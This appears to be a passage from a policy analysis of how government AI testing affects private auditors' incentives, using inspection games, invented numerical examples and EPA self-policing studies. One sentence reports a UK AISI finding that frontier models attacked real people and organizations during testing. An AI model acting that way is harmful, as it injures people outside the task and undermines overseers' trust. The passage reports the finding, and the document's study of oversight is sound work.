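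If V/c = 0.6 and K/c = 0.8, the auditor finds 60% of flaws when the government never reacts, 40% when it reacts a quarter of the time, and none when it reacts three-quarters of the time. An auditor that wants the government to act, perhaps a nonprofit that favors slower releases, has a negative K and searches harder as r, the rate at which the government reacts, rises. So the effect of government reactions on the auditor's search depends on whether the auditor agrees with the government about what should follow from a finding.

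Whether an auditor looks for flaws depends partly on whether it can withhold its findings from the government. If it can, it has no reason to avoid finding a flaw, because it can tell only the lab and still get the flaw fixed. A law that required auditors to report everything would remove that option, and some auditors might then prefer not to look. A lab could likewise choose not to look when it runs its own tests. Not looking would be less useful if the government also tested the model, since it might find the flaw anyway. Requiring auditors to hand over their reports is therefore more likely to discourage them and labs from looking for flaws than having the NSA test the model directly.

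*Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes the general problem as a trade-off between using information well once someone has it and encouraging people to gather it. Once an auditor has found a flaw, it's usually best if every overseer knows. But an auditor that expects its findings to be shared may search less.

There may even be a case for an auditor that keeps some findings from the government. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) models an agency between a political leader and an outside source of information. The agency may keep the leader from receiving or acting on information, but because its policy preferences differ from the leader's, the source may also produce better information than the leader could get directly. By analogy, a lab might show an auditor internal records that it would never volunteer to the NSA. The auditor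 could then get more problems fixed, even though the government would hear about fewer of them.

### What governments and evaluators disclose

Gailmard's model assumes that everything one overseer learns reaches the others. American government testing in late 2026 fell far short of this. CAISI used to publish assessments of AI models and share findings with outside researchers. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told it to stop publishing the assessments while the administration carried out Trump's executive order, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally and coordinate with other agencies.

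CAISI still wasn't publishing its findings in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, although others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

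Basic facts about the tests have been hard to get. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that by May 11 the announcement was no longer on the department's website. Under the confidential federal testing framework, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part, CBS News reports. Some companies disclose their participation anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

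The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the US government's AI evaluation framework. The government gave it 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration also declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

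More of the British government's findings reach the public. Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by UK AISI. A private evaluator could use a result like that to decide what to test next.

But UK AISI can only report on models it gets to test. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to a Politico story, and neither company had confirmed it when ITPro published. UK AISI tested Astra before its release but had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's director wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United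 States had access to that model.

If the Politico story is right, American testing delayed or prevented British testing. Lost access would then have crowded out UK AISI's tests, even if UK AISI thought they were as useful as ever. Private evaluators outside the United States could lose access in the same way.

Private auditors face limits too, since a lab can influence what they publish. The Associated Press points out that a lab can also restrict their access or do without their evaluations. So unless a contract or law provides otherwise, an auditor's findings may reach the government only if the lab agrees. Because the lab is the only party that may hear from every overseer, it is well placed to decide what each learns about the others' work.

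When the government withholds its findings, an outside auditor can't rely on them in place of its own work. But if the lab fixes whatever the government finds, the auditor has less left to find and so less reason to search. The auditor also doesn't know where the government has already looked, so it may repeat the government's work. Secrecy can also give a lab's customers false confidence. If they know that a model went through federal testing but not what the tests covered, they may ask for fewer outside audits.

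### Sharing methods and results

If the government announces that a model is safe, an auditor may decide that testing it again isn't worth the money. Sharing the test method doesn't have this drawback, because the auditor still has to run the test to learn anything, but at a lower cost.

Suppose that a chemistry test costs $800,000 to build and $50,000 to run on each model, and that clients will pay $100,000 per model for the results. An evaluator that builds the test has to sell 16 evaluations to break even. If the government provides the test for free, the first sale is profitable. It would still be profitable if government testing made clients less interested and they would pay only $70,000. Overall, the evaluator might enter the market because of the government's work, even though government tests replace some of the demand for its own. (These figures are invented.)

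Scale AI's partnership with CAISI is a real case with some of these features, although the private company did much of the building. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark Scale developed under the partnership. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that they often answered questions even when they recognized them as possibly dangerous. The government gained a new test, and the public gained results from a private evaluator while CAISI wasn't publishing its own. Scale might have built something similar without the partnership, so this isn't clear evidence of crowding in.

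A shared test also becomes less useful as more people see it. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means they do well on those questions without improving in general. Scale therefore keeps its test data private. Overseers could share tests with each other on condition that labs don't see them, but they would then all miss whatever the tests miss.

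Sharing results can help too, depending on what they are and when they arrive. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Of the jar's 100 balls, 60 matched its color. Participants saw four balls for free, drawn at random with replacement, and could pay to see five more. According to the paper's subtitle, whether free information crowds out paid information is "a Matter of Timing".

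The odds in this game suggest one reason timing could matter. For someone who has seen nothing, five balls raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 68%. For someone who has already seen four free balls of the same color, five more raise it only from 83.5% to 83.9%, so paying for them is almost pointless. But if the free balls are two of each color, the chance is still 50%, and five more help as much as they would have at the start. Only people who see the free balls before deciding whether to buy more can save their money for the cases where it helps.

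An auditor that sees the government's results before planning its own work can likewise use them to decide what to examine. If the government found that a model's cyber safeguards held up against every attack it tried, the auditor could spend its time elsewhere. If the results were mixed, the auditor would have a reason to investigate and know where to begin.

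## How the type of pressure changes the interaction

Besides searching for a lab's flaws, a government can set a minimum safety standard, fine labs that break a rule, inspect their records, publish what it learns, protect cooperative labs from some lawsuits, or just give advice. An auditor has fewer tools, mainly publicity and the power to withhold a favorable report. Even if the government and the auditor search equally hard, a new fine may affect the auditor very differently from a new minimum standard.

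### A vendor, its customer and an auditor

Few formal models include several overseers of one AI company. Burnat and Davidson (2026) come close in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. They model a vendor that sells an AI system to another business, the deployer. The deployer acts as an overseer because it can monitor the system after buying it and demand compensation for harm. A regulator and an independent auditor also put pressure on the vendor, but the strength of that pressure is fixed in advance rather than chosen by the regulator or the auditor.

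The vendor moves first. It chooses how easy to make its system to audit, t, and how much work to do on preventing harm, e. The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to buy, and then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. Evidence that someone could act on appears with probability

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help. Each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

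The vendor gains from selling, pays for t and e, and expects to lose λF(θ − e)(p + Δ) in penalties, where λF is the size of the penalties and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits that the vendor can't block. The deployer suffers from any harm but recovers a share δ/(1 + s) of its losses when there is evidence, where s is the cost of switching to another vendor. A deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave recovers less, so evidence is worth less to it and it monitors less.

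Until the risk reaches zero, the vendor's best choice of e is

e = (λF/k)(H + Δ),

where k reflects the cost of prevention and H is the pressure that comes from the system's auditability and the deployer's monitoring. The vendor makes its system only as auditable as customers' purchasing rules require, since further evidence would raise its expected penalties. If it meets that visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance.

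In their worked example, θ is 0.6, the purchasing rules require t = 0.2, and most other values are 1. The table adds a row for weak audits (Δ = 0.1), which follows from their equations but isn't one of their three settings.

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
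| Low switching costs, weak audits | 0.08 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Low switching costs, strong audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Independent audits crowd out the deployer's monitoring. The weak audits would have raised prevention by 0.10 if the deployer had kept monitoring as much as before, but the deployer cuts its monitoring by about a quarter, so prevention rises by only 0.07. The deployer monitors less only because a safer system leaves it less harm to seek compensation for. The audits don't duplicate its work, because nothing the auditor finds enters the deployer's payoff. This crowding out can reduce the gain from audits but can't eliminate it, and little is lost when an overseer stops monitoring because the danger has gone.

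The formula for e also shows that audits and penalties work only in combination. Since λF multiplies both H and Δ, a vendor that faces no penalties does nothing, however many auditors examine it. An exception is liability for actual harm, which Burnat and Davidson find increases prevention even when nobody can verify what the vendor did.

The model can't show whether an auditor would do less after a government mandate, because its auditor never makes a choice. It also assumes that the deployer sees how much prevention the vendor has done, so the purpose of monitoring is to collect evidence for a claim, not to learn whether the system is safe. An evaluator hired to find unknown dangers has a different job. Burnat and Davidson suggest ways to test their predictions, but the results so far are theoretical.

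*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it includes both regulators and a "commentariat" as players, alongside AI developers and users. The commentariat can put effort into getting good information or investigate less. It affects developers only through users, who rely partly on what it says when deciding whether to trust a system, so it resembles a newspaper more than an auditor with access to a lab. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population over time.

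### Three ways to combine pressure

Simpler examples can show how the auditor's own choice depends on what the government does. The ones that follow are invented, and no published model lies behind them. Let s be a lab's level of safety, where 1 is as safe as the auditor would like. The auditor chooses how much pressure to apply, r, to minimize

(1 − s)²/2 + 0.25r²/2.

The first term of the sum is the harm from falling short of 1, and the second is the cost of applying pressure. If the auditor is the lab's only overseer, s equals r and the best choice is r = 0.8, because any pressure beyond that costs more than the harm it prevents.

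If the government also applies pressure g, and this adds to the auditor's pressure, then safety is s = r + g and the auditor chooses r = 0.8(1 − g). Government pressure of 0.4 reduces the auditor's from 0.8 to 0.48, so safety rises only from 0.8 to 0.88. The auditor's reduction offsets four-fifths of the government's pressure. This might describe two overseers who can each embarrass a lab or delay a release, so that the lab responds to their combined pressure.

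Under a minimum standard, the lab's safety is instead the higher of the standard and the level the auditor's pressure achieves. Suppose the standard is 0.6. The auditor could still push the lab to 0.8, but this would take as much effort as it would without the standard and raise safety by only 0.2. The auditor would lose 0.10 if it kept up the pressure and 0.08 if it stopped, so it stops, and safety falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

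Any standard between 0.553 and 0.8 makes the lab less safe because the auditor gives up. Below 0.553, the auditor acts as if there were no standard, and above 0.8, the standard makes the lab safer than the auditor would have. The worst standard is just high enough to make the auditor give up, so a legislature that raised its standard from 0.55 to 0.56 would reduce safety from 0.8 to 0.56. Raising the cost of pressure shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If pressure cost the auditor four times as much, it would choose 0.5 without a standard, and any standard between 0.293 and 0.5 would make the lab less safe.

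The harm depends on the auditor having to start from nothing. If it can instead build on the standard and supply only the pressure that takes the lab beyond 0.6, it adds 0.32 and safety reaches 0.92. An auditor is more likely to be able to build on the standard if the law makes labs keep records the auditor can use, or if customers pay extra for a lab that exceeds the legal minimum. This is less likely if customers treat legal compliance as proof that a model is safe, because the auditor then has to persuade them from scratch that compliance isn't enough.

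Finally, the auditor's evidence might matter only because the government can punish the lab for what the auditor finds. Let g now be the strength of the government's sanctions and let s = r × g. The auditor's best choice becomes

r = g/(g² + 0.25).

Without sanctions, the auditor makes no effort because its reports would change nothing. As the strength of sanctions, g, increases from 0.25 to 0.5, the auditor's effort rises from 0.8 to 1.0 because each finding has more effect on the lab. Safety rises throughout, but beyond g = 0.5 effort falls, returning to 0.8 at g = 1, because strong sanctions make the lab fairly safe with less evidence.

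| Government's pressure (g), or its standard | Auditor, if pressures add | Safety | Auditor, with a minimum standard | Safety | Auditor, if it relies on sanctions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

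The auditor's effort is a poor guide to safety in this table. The auditor applies the same pressure under a standard of 0.25 as under sanctions of 0.25, but the lab is four times as safe under the standard, because the auditor doesn't need the government's help in that case.

Some critics of AI evaluations think that labs face sanctions near the bottom of the range. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require external audits and action on worrying results, and that no such regulations exist. It adds that work on evaluations crowds out work to pass such rules. If that is right, private auditing could weaken government oversight, just as government oversight could weaken private auditing.

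The argument goes too far if it means that an evaluation has no effect without a law behind it. A lab may fix a flaw because it doesn't want customers to hear about it, or because its own staff are alarmed. Audits then have some effect even at g = 0, so part of their pressure on the lab adds to the government's and part depends on sanctions. But the post does identify the most important assumption, which is that auditors depend on the government to act on their findings. The more they do, the more likely a mandate with real penalties is to make them work harder.

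### Penalties and inspections

The auditor in the sanctions example wants the lab to be safe. Other inspectors mainly want to catch violations, perhaps because their employers judge them on that. With these inspectors, a heavier penalty can have a surprising effect. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) compares taking an umbrella with speeding. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but the police may patrol more if more people speed. He calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

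The standard model of this is the inspection game. Suppose a lab gains b from a violation, such as skipping a safety test it promised to run, and pays a fine F if an inspector catches it. If the inspector checks with probability q, and checks never miss a violation, the lab expects to gain b − qF by violating. Checking costs the inspector k, and catching a violation is worth V to it. If the lab violates with probability v, a check is worthwhile when vV exceeds k.

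Neither side can settle on a fixed plan as long as F is greater than b and V is greater than k. If the lab always complied, the inspector would stop checking, and the lab would then violate. If the lab always violated, the inspector would always check, and the lab would then comply. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The inspector checks with probability q = b/F, which leaves the lab with nothing to gain from choosing either option over the other. The lab violates with probability v = k/V, which makes the expected value of a check equal to its cost.

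In an example with invented numbers, a violation saves the lab $10 million and the fine is $40 million, so the inspector checks 25% of the time. A check costs $0.5 million and catching a violation is worth $5 million to the inspector, so the lab violates 10% of the time. If the government doubles the fine to $80 million, inspections halve to 12.5%, but the violation rate, v, stays at 10% because its formula doesn't include the fine, F. Uncaught violations therefore rise from 7.5% to 8.75% of opportunities.

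Tsebelis's general result is that changing one player's payoffs in a game like this changes the other player's behavior. A larger fine changes the lab's payoffs, so the inspector responds. To change the lab's behavior, the government would have to change the inspector's payoffs, for example by making checks cheaper. Halving the cost of a check would halve the violation rate without changing the inspection rate.

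Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game between two AI models in training, where one solves problems and the other decides whether to audit the answer. A harsher penalty for the solver makes audits rarer. How often the solver behaves well depends on the auditor's rewards, and equals

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

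With values of 10, 1 and 2, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. If the auditor isn't penalized for false alarms, that rises to 90%. By analogy, protecting human auditors from lawsuits over honest mistakes might deter labs more than a heavier fine would. But AI labs can do things that the models in the study can't, such as choose their auditors.

The inspection game also predicts that adding a second inspector can leave the violation rate unchanged. Suppose a mandate makes the government check the lab at random 10% of the time, while the fine is still $40 million. The lab is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of at least one check is 25%. An auditor who values each violation it catches, whether or not the government also catches it, therefore cuts its own checks from 25% to about 17%. The chance of at least one check stays at 25%, and the violation rate stays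 the same. If the government checked more than 25% of the time, the lab would stop violating and the auditor would find no violations.

Penalties and inspections together reduce the auditor's checks further. If the government still checks 10% of the time, a fine of $80 million would reduce the auditor's checks to under 3%. All of this assumes that the lab lets the auditor in, but a lab planning a violation could decline a voluntary audit unless refusing would arouse suspicion.

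### Objections to the penalty result

The claim that fines don't reduce violations assumes that the inspector chooses how often to check. If a law sets the inspection rate, the inspector can't respond to a larger fine by checking less. At a fixed rate of 20%, the lab in the example expects to pay $8 million when the fine is $40 million, so it still gains from violating. When the fine is $80 million, it expects to pay $16 million, so it complies. A testing mandate thus allows larger fines to deter violations, which may be one of the better arguments for having both.

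The size of the fine also matters if it starts out very low. If a violation is worth $10 million to the lab and the fine is $8 million, the lab would always violate, even if the inspector caught it every time. Raising the fine above $10 million would cut the violation rate from 100% to 10%, but raising it further would make no difference.

The result also assumes that every check costs the same. An agency with a few skilled inspectors may find the tenth check harder to staff than the first. If checking with probability q costs c·q²/2, the inspector's best choice is q = vV/c, so v = cq/V. The lab's incentives still fix q at b/F, so doubling the fine now halves both inspections and violations. From the same starting point as before, inspections fall from 25% to 12.5% and violations from 10% to 5%. Rising costs seem more realistic for AI testing, where few people have the skills.

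Letting violations vary in seriousness doesn't change the result by itself; the costs of inspection matter more. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a company that chooses how thoroughly to remove people's data from a trained AI model, and an auditor that chooses how intensively to check. In a simplified game of this kind where every check costs the same, a larger fine still reduces only how intensively the auditor checks.

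Checks can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a general version of the game in which an inspection catches a violator only with probability λ. Adding λ to the example makes the inspection rate b/(λF) and the violation rate k/(λV). If a check finds only half of violations, the lab in the original example violates 20% of the time instead of 10%. Better tests reduce violations, unlike larger fines. They also reduce the number of checks, but this crowding out is harmless because each check is more likely to catch a violator.

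*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about India's data protection rules, which require some companies to have an independent audit every year. It argues that the yearly cycle matters less than how much each audit detects. If an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, it has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Perfect detection would raise the three-year figure to 78%, while a fourth audit at the old detection rate would raise it to 79%. Better detection is therefore preferable only if it is cheaper than another audit. That may be true of the automated checks the paper recommends, but it is less clear for testing a new AI model for unknown dangers.

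The equilibrium may not describe real behavior because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, it generally isn't stable. If the two sides adjust gradually, they may cycle from lax inspection to violations, a crackdown, compliance, and back to lax inspection. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by changing the rewards during training, and reported up to 52% fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) on programming tests. A regulator changes its fines far more slowly than that. Field evidence from other industries is needed to judge whether real companies respond to fines as the theory predicts.

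The inspection game and the sanctions example both predict that when penalties are already heavy, making them heavier leads an auditor to do less. Their predictions differ when penalties are close to zero. An auditor who wants safety gives up because its reports have no effect, while an auditor who wants to catch violators has many to catch. A government that introduces its first penalties for AI labs should therefore expect more effort from evaluators who care about outcomes, and perhaps less from firms whose income depends on finding violations.

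### Publicity and standards nobody enforces

A government standard can help a private overseer even if the government can't enforce it. Volden and Wiseman (2015), in *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation*, model a company that chooses between high and low quality, which its customers can't tell apart when they buy. The government announces either a high or a low standard but can enforce only the low one, so the high standard amounts to advice, as a guidance document might. An activist then investigates the company and publicizes the result.

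The standard matters because it affects what customers will pay. In the model, customers value high quality twice as much if the government has announced the high standard. If they could see quality, the company would provide high quality whenever the government endorsed it. But they can't, and the model assumes they are too trusting to suspect the company, so without an activist the company would always provide low quality.

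The activist chooses an effort level, e, of at least 2. With probability 1/e its report doesn't change customers' minds, with probability 1/(2e) they believe a mistaken report, and otherwise they believe a correct one. The activist wants customers to know the truth, and Z, which Volden and Wiseman describe as its zeal, measures how much. A zealous activist investigates hard enough that the company chooses high quality, and an indifferent one doesn't. At intermediate levels of zeal, the company sometimes chooses high quality and sometimes low, as in the inspection game.

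Volden and Wiseman prove that, in that middle range, an activist can keep the company in check with less effort if the government has announced the high standard, because exposure harms the company more when customers care more about quality. They call the standard and the activist complements, although the activist may end up working less.

An example with made-up values shows how this can happen. Suppose customers start out 70% confident in the company, high quality adds moderately to its costs, and the activist's zeal is 30. (In the model's notation, d − c is 2, η is 0.3, and the company weighs both periods equally.) Under the low standard, the activist's effort is 5.4 and the company chooses high quality 56% of the time. Under the high standard, the activist's effort falls to 4.9 and the company always chooses high quality. The government has crowded out the activist if we count only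 hours spent investigating, but the product is better, and the activist is satisfied with less work because the company's reputation is now accurate.

An AI evaluator that publishes its results could benefit in the same way. If a government body recommended a particular test of cyber safeguards, failing it might worry a lab's customers more, even if no law required the lab to pass. Customers would have to hear about the failure, and Volden and Wiseman acknowledge that the effect would be weaker if customers doubted the standard. They also find that companies with valuable brands are generally easier to discipline when the standard is high, which could apply more to the best-known AI labs than to a little-known developer.

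Government publicity is more likely to replace the evaluator's publicity. Volden and Wiseman point out that government safety alerts and investigations could inform the market much as an activist does. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers journalists in a similar role, so an evaluator might compete with them too.

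A company's reasons for improving also change when a regulator is active. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts when no regulator is active, and campaigning benefits activists and hurts companies. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to head off public rules, and campaigning instead hurts activists and benefits companies. An evaluator that pressed a lab to make voluntary commitments could therefore help the lab avoid a stricter law that the evaluator would have preferred.

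### When a rule binds only one company

A weak rule can also reduce safety by changing what companies expect of each other. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both firms build the product rather than oversee it, so the result isn't direct evidence about audits.

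The general developer first brings the technology to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The two companies share revenue of rβ₁, which rises with safety. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either or both.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if both companies receive some of the revenue, there is always a weak rule for the specialist that makes the final product less safe than no rule would. In their example, with r and both costs set to 1, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, but only 0.49 when the specialist must meet a minimum of 0.49.

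The rule lowers safety only slightly, but it shifts the general developer's share of the work to the specialist. Suppose the companies split revenue equally. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875 after costs. With the rule, the general developer contributes nothing, because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. With the same split, any required minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety from 0.5 to that minimum, a drop of almost a quarter at worst.

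Rules for both companies can raise both safety and profits compared with no rules. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety rises from 0.5 to 1, and with an equal split each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't have made this deal on their own, because once the general developer had invested, the specialist would have saved money by doing less. Regulation makes each company's promise credible, which might explain why some companies ask for it.

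The same thing happens in a simulation with three specialists, where companies choose performance as well as safety. A rule for the specialists alone makes the product less safe in two of the three uses, but suitable rules for both levels avoid this. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues that policymakers should ask what each company in the chain must contribute to make a product safe, and how a rule for one company will change what the others do.

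An auditor that knows the government will force a lab up to a minimum standard has less reason to push the lab itself, and could leave that work to the government, just as the general developer leaves work to the specialist. But the general developer saves money and keeps its share of the revenue, while an auditor that stops auditing may lose its income. The auditor would also have to believe that the government will enforce the standard. The mechanism makes the minimum-standard example more plausible, but it doesn't show how often auditors behave this way.

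Market pressure can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which companies that use an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. In that market, competition among those companies generally increases investment in safety. A general developer whose customers would pay for safety therefore has a reason to keep investing even when a rule makes someone else responsible. An auditor whose clients value its approval has a similar reason to keep auditing.

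### Expected effects by type of pressure

Legal relief is the only type of government pressure that works by making audits attractive to the lab. Suppose a law protected labs from some lawsuits if they passed an independent audit. If the protection saved a lab an expected $5 million and the audit cost $3 million, the lab would pay for an audit it might otherwise have refused. Audits would become more common, but labs would look for the easiest one that qualified. Burnat and Davidson find that liability for actual harm makes companies more careful even when nobody can verify their conduct. The law would remove some of that liability, so it would improve a lab's behavior overall only if the audit did more to improve it than the lost liability had.

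The table lists how each type of government pressure would probably affect a voluntary auditor. The predictions come from models and invented examples, not from measurements at AI labs.

| Type of government pressure | Expected effect on the auditor | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Stops, if the standard is somewhat below what the auditor would have achieved. Safety falls. | The auditor can't build on the standard. |
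| Minimum standard that the auditor can build on | Does less, but safety rises. | The auditor pays only for improvements beyond the standard. |
| Penalty, where penalties were weak | Does more. | The auditor wants safety, and its findings matter only if the government acts on them. |
| Penalty, where penalties were already strong | Does less. | The auditor can choose how often to check. |
| Inspection | Does less, and may stop. | The lab responds to the total chance of being caught, and the auditor wants to catch violations. |
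| Publicity | Does less. | Both overseers inform the same customers about the same risks. |
| Advice, such as a standard without enforcement | Achieves more with less effort. | Customers trust the advice and hear when a lab ignores it. |
| Legal relief for audited labs | Gets more work, though perhaps shallower. | The relief is worth more to the lab than the audit costs. |

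## Evidence on threats and inspections from other industries

The models in the previous section make conflicting predictions about penalties and inspections, and the best field tests of those predictions come from factories. Researchers have studied industrial plants regulated by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and clothing factories that supply the retailer Gap. They measured how companies behaved under pressure, such as how often they reported or repeated their own violations, but not how hard outside auditors searched. The results are therefore direct evidence on whether pressure makes a company take its own safety work seriously, but only indirect evidence on whether one overseer crowds out another.

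### Watching and threatening

A company that checks its own compliance with environmental law may uncover evidence that regulators later use against it. The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy is meant to make companies less afraid to check, by reducing fines for violations they find and disclose. EPA fines recover what the company gained by breaking the law and add a punishment called the gravity component. As Pfaff and Sanchirico explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the EPA waives the entire gravity component if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. It waives 75% if the company meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

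In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies that promise to regulate themselves do so. They looked at hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. They counted a facility as committed to self-regulation if it used the EPA's Audit Policy, because companies that use the policy agree to set up internal compliance procedures. They compared facilities by how closely regulators watched them and by whether the EPA had explicitly threatened them with punishment before they committed.

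Facilities that committed themselves went on to comply better if regulators were watching them closely. Those that started self-regulating only after the EPA said it would punish them didn't improve, according to an account of the research in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. (The same account says that threats decrease compliance, but the result it describes is a lack of improvement, which is a weaker finding.)

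Short attributes the difference to motive. She thinks self-regulation depends partly on people wanting to do the right thing, and that coercion turns it into a "cat-and-mouse game". An honest internal audit will sometimes turn up bad news, and managers who agreed to the audit only to avoid a fine have little reason to welcome that news. James Salzman, a law professor who used to manage environmental affairs for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, told the Review that self-audits need support from senior management, which is less likely "at gunpoint", though he thinks big penalties generally lead to better compliance.

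Another possible explanation is that companies that wait for a threat before promising anything are the ones that care least about compliance. In that case, the threat didn't weaken their motivation, because they had little to begin with. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through on their commitments, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out Short's. If Short is right, a regulator that threatens a company that was about to volunteer weakens the company's motivation to comply. If the companies differed from the start, the threat does no harm, but a company that promises only because of it is unlikely to keep its promise.

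The finding about surveillance probably carries over to AI labs in one respect. A lab that promises to restrict access to its model weights has more reason to keep the promise if a government inspector might ask for the logs. But a Clean Air Act inspector can compare a plant's emissions with a legal limit. There is often no similar legal limit for what an AI model can do, and a lab can more easily satisfy an inspector who doesn't know what to measure.

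The finding about threats is harder to apply to AI labs, because the facilities were promising to audit themselves. An outside audit doesn't depend on the sincerity of the lab's managers in the same way, but they still have to answer questions and hand over records. A lab that hired an auditor only because the White House pressed it to might cooperate only as much as the contract requires.

### Which companies report their own violations

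Short and Toffel's earlier article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), looked at why companies promise to police themselves in the first place, by studying what leads facilities to disclose violations under the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Government enforcement therefore seemed to encourage self-reporting, an effect similar to crowding in.

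Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's Audit Policy. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that didn't use it. Large companies disclosed more than small ones, and disclosures were more likely to concern reporting rules than emissions or permits. Stretesky concludes that agencies like the EPA can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

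The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group. The 551 companies in that group hadn't used the policy, and all of them had been caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Inspections are one of the main ways to catch violators, so these companies had probably been inspected more often than others that hadn't used the policy.

An invented example shows how this could hide a real effect. Suppose that 10,000 companies have each broken a law, and inspectors have recently visited half of them. A visit doubles the rate of disclosure, so 8% of the visited companies (400) disclose their violation, compared with 4% of the others (200). Among the companies that don't disclose, the EPA then catches 20% of those visited (920) and 10% of those not visited (480), the latter through tips or paperwork. About two-thirds of the companies that disclosed had received a visit, but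 so had about two-thirds of the companies that the EPA caught. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that visits make no difference to disclosure.

The size of the problem depends partly on which inspections the researcher counts. Leaving out the inspection that caught each company would reduce the problem, but wouldn't eliminate it if regulators keep returning to the same places.

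Stretesky's choice of caught violators as the comparison group also has an advantage. Every company in his study had broken a rule and so had a violation to disclose, whereas a broader comparison group would include companies with nothing to disclose. A broader group could also exaggerate the effect of enforcement. Inspectors tend to visit plants they suspect, and plants with many violations have more to report, so inspections and disclosures could rise together even if neither caused the other. A comparison with caught violators tends to hide the effect of enforcement instead.

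The studies also differ in that Short and Toffel looked at facilities and Stretesky looked at companies. If an inspection at one plant leads its manager to disclose a violation, the effect could be hard to see in the record of a company with fifty plants. Enforcement seems likely to prompt some disclosure, but the evidence is too mixed to say how much.

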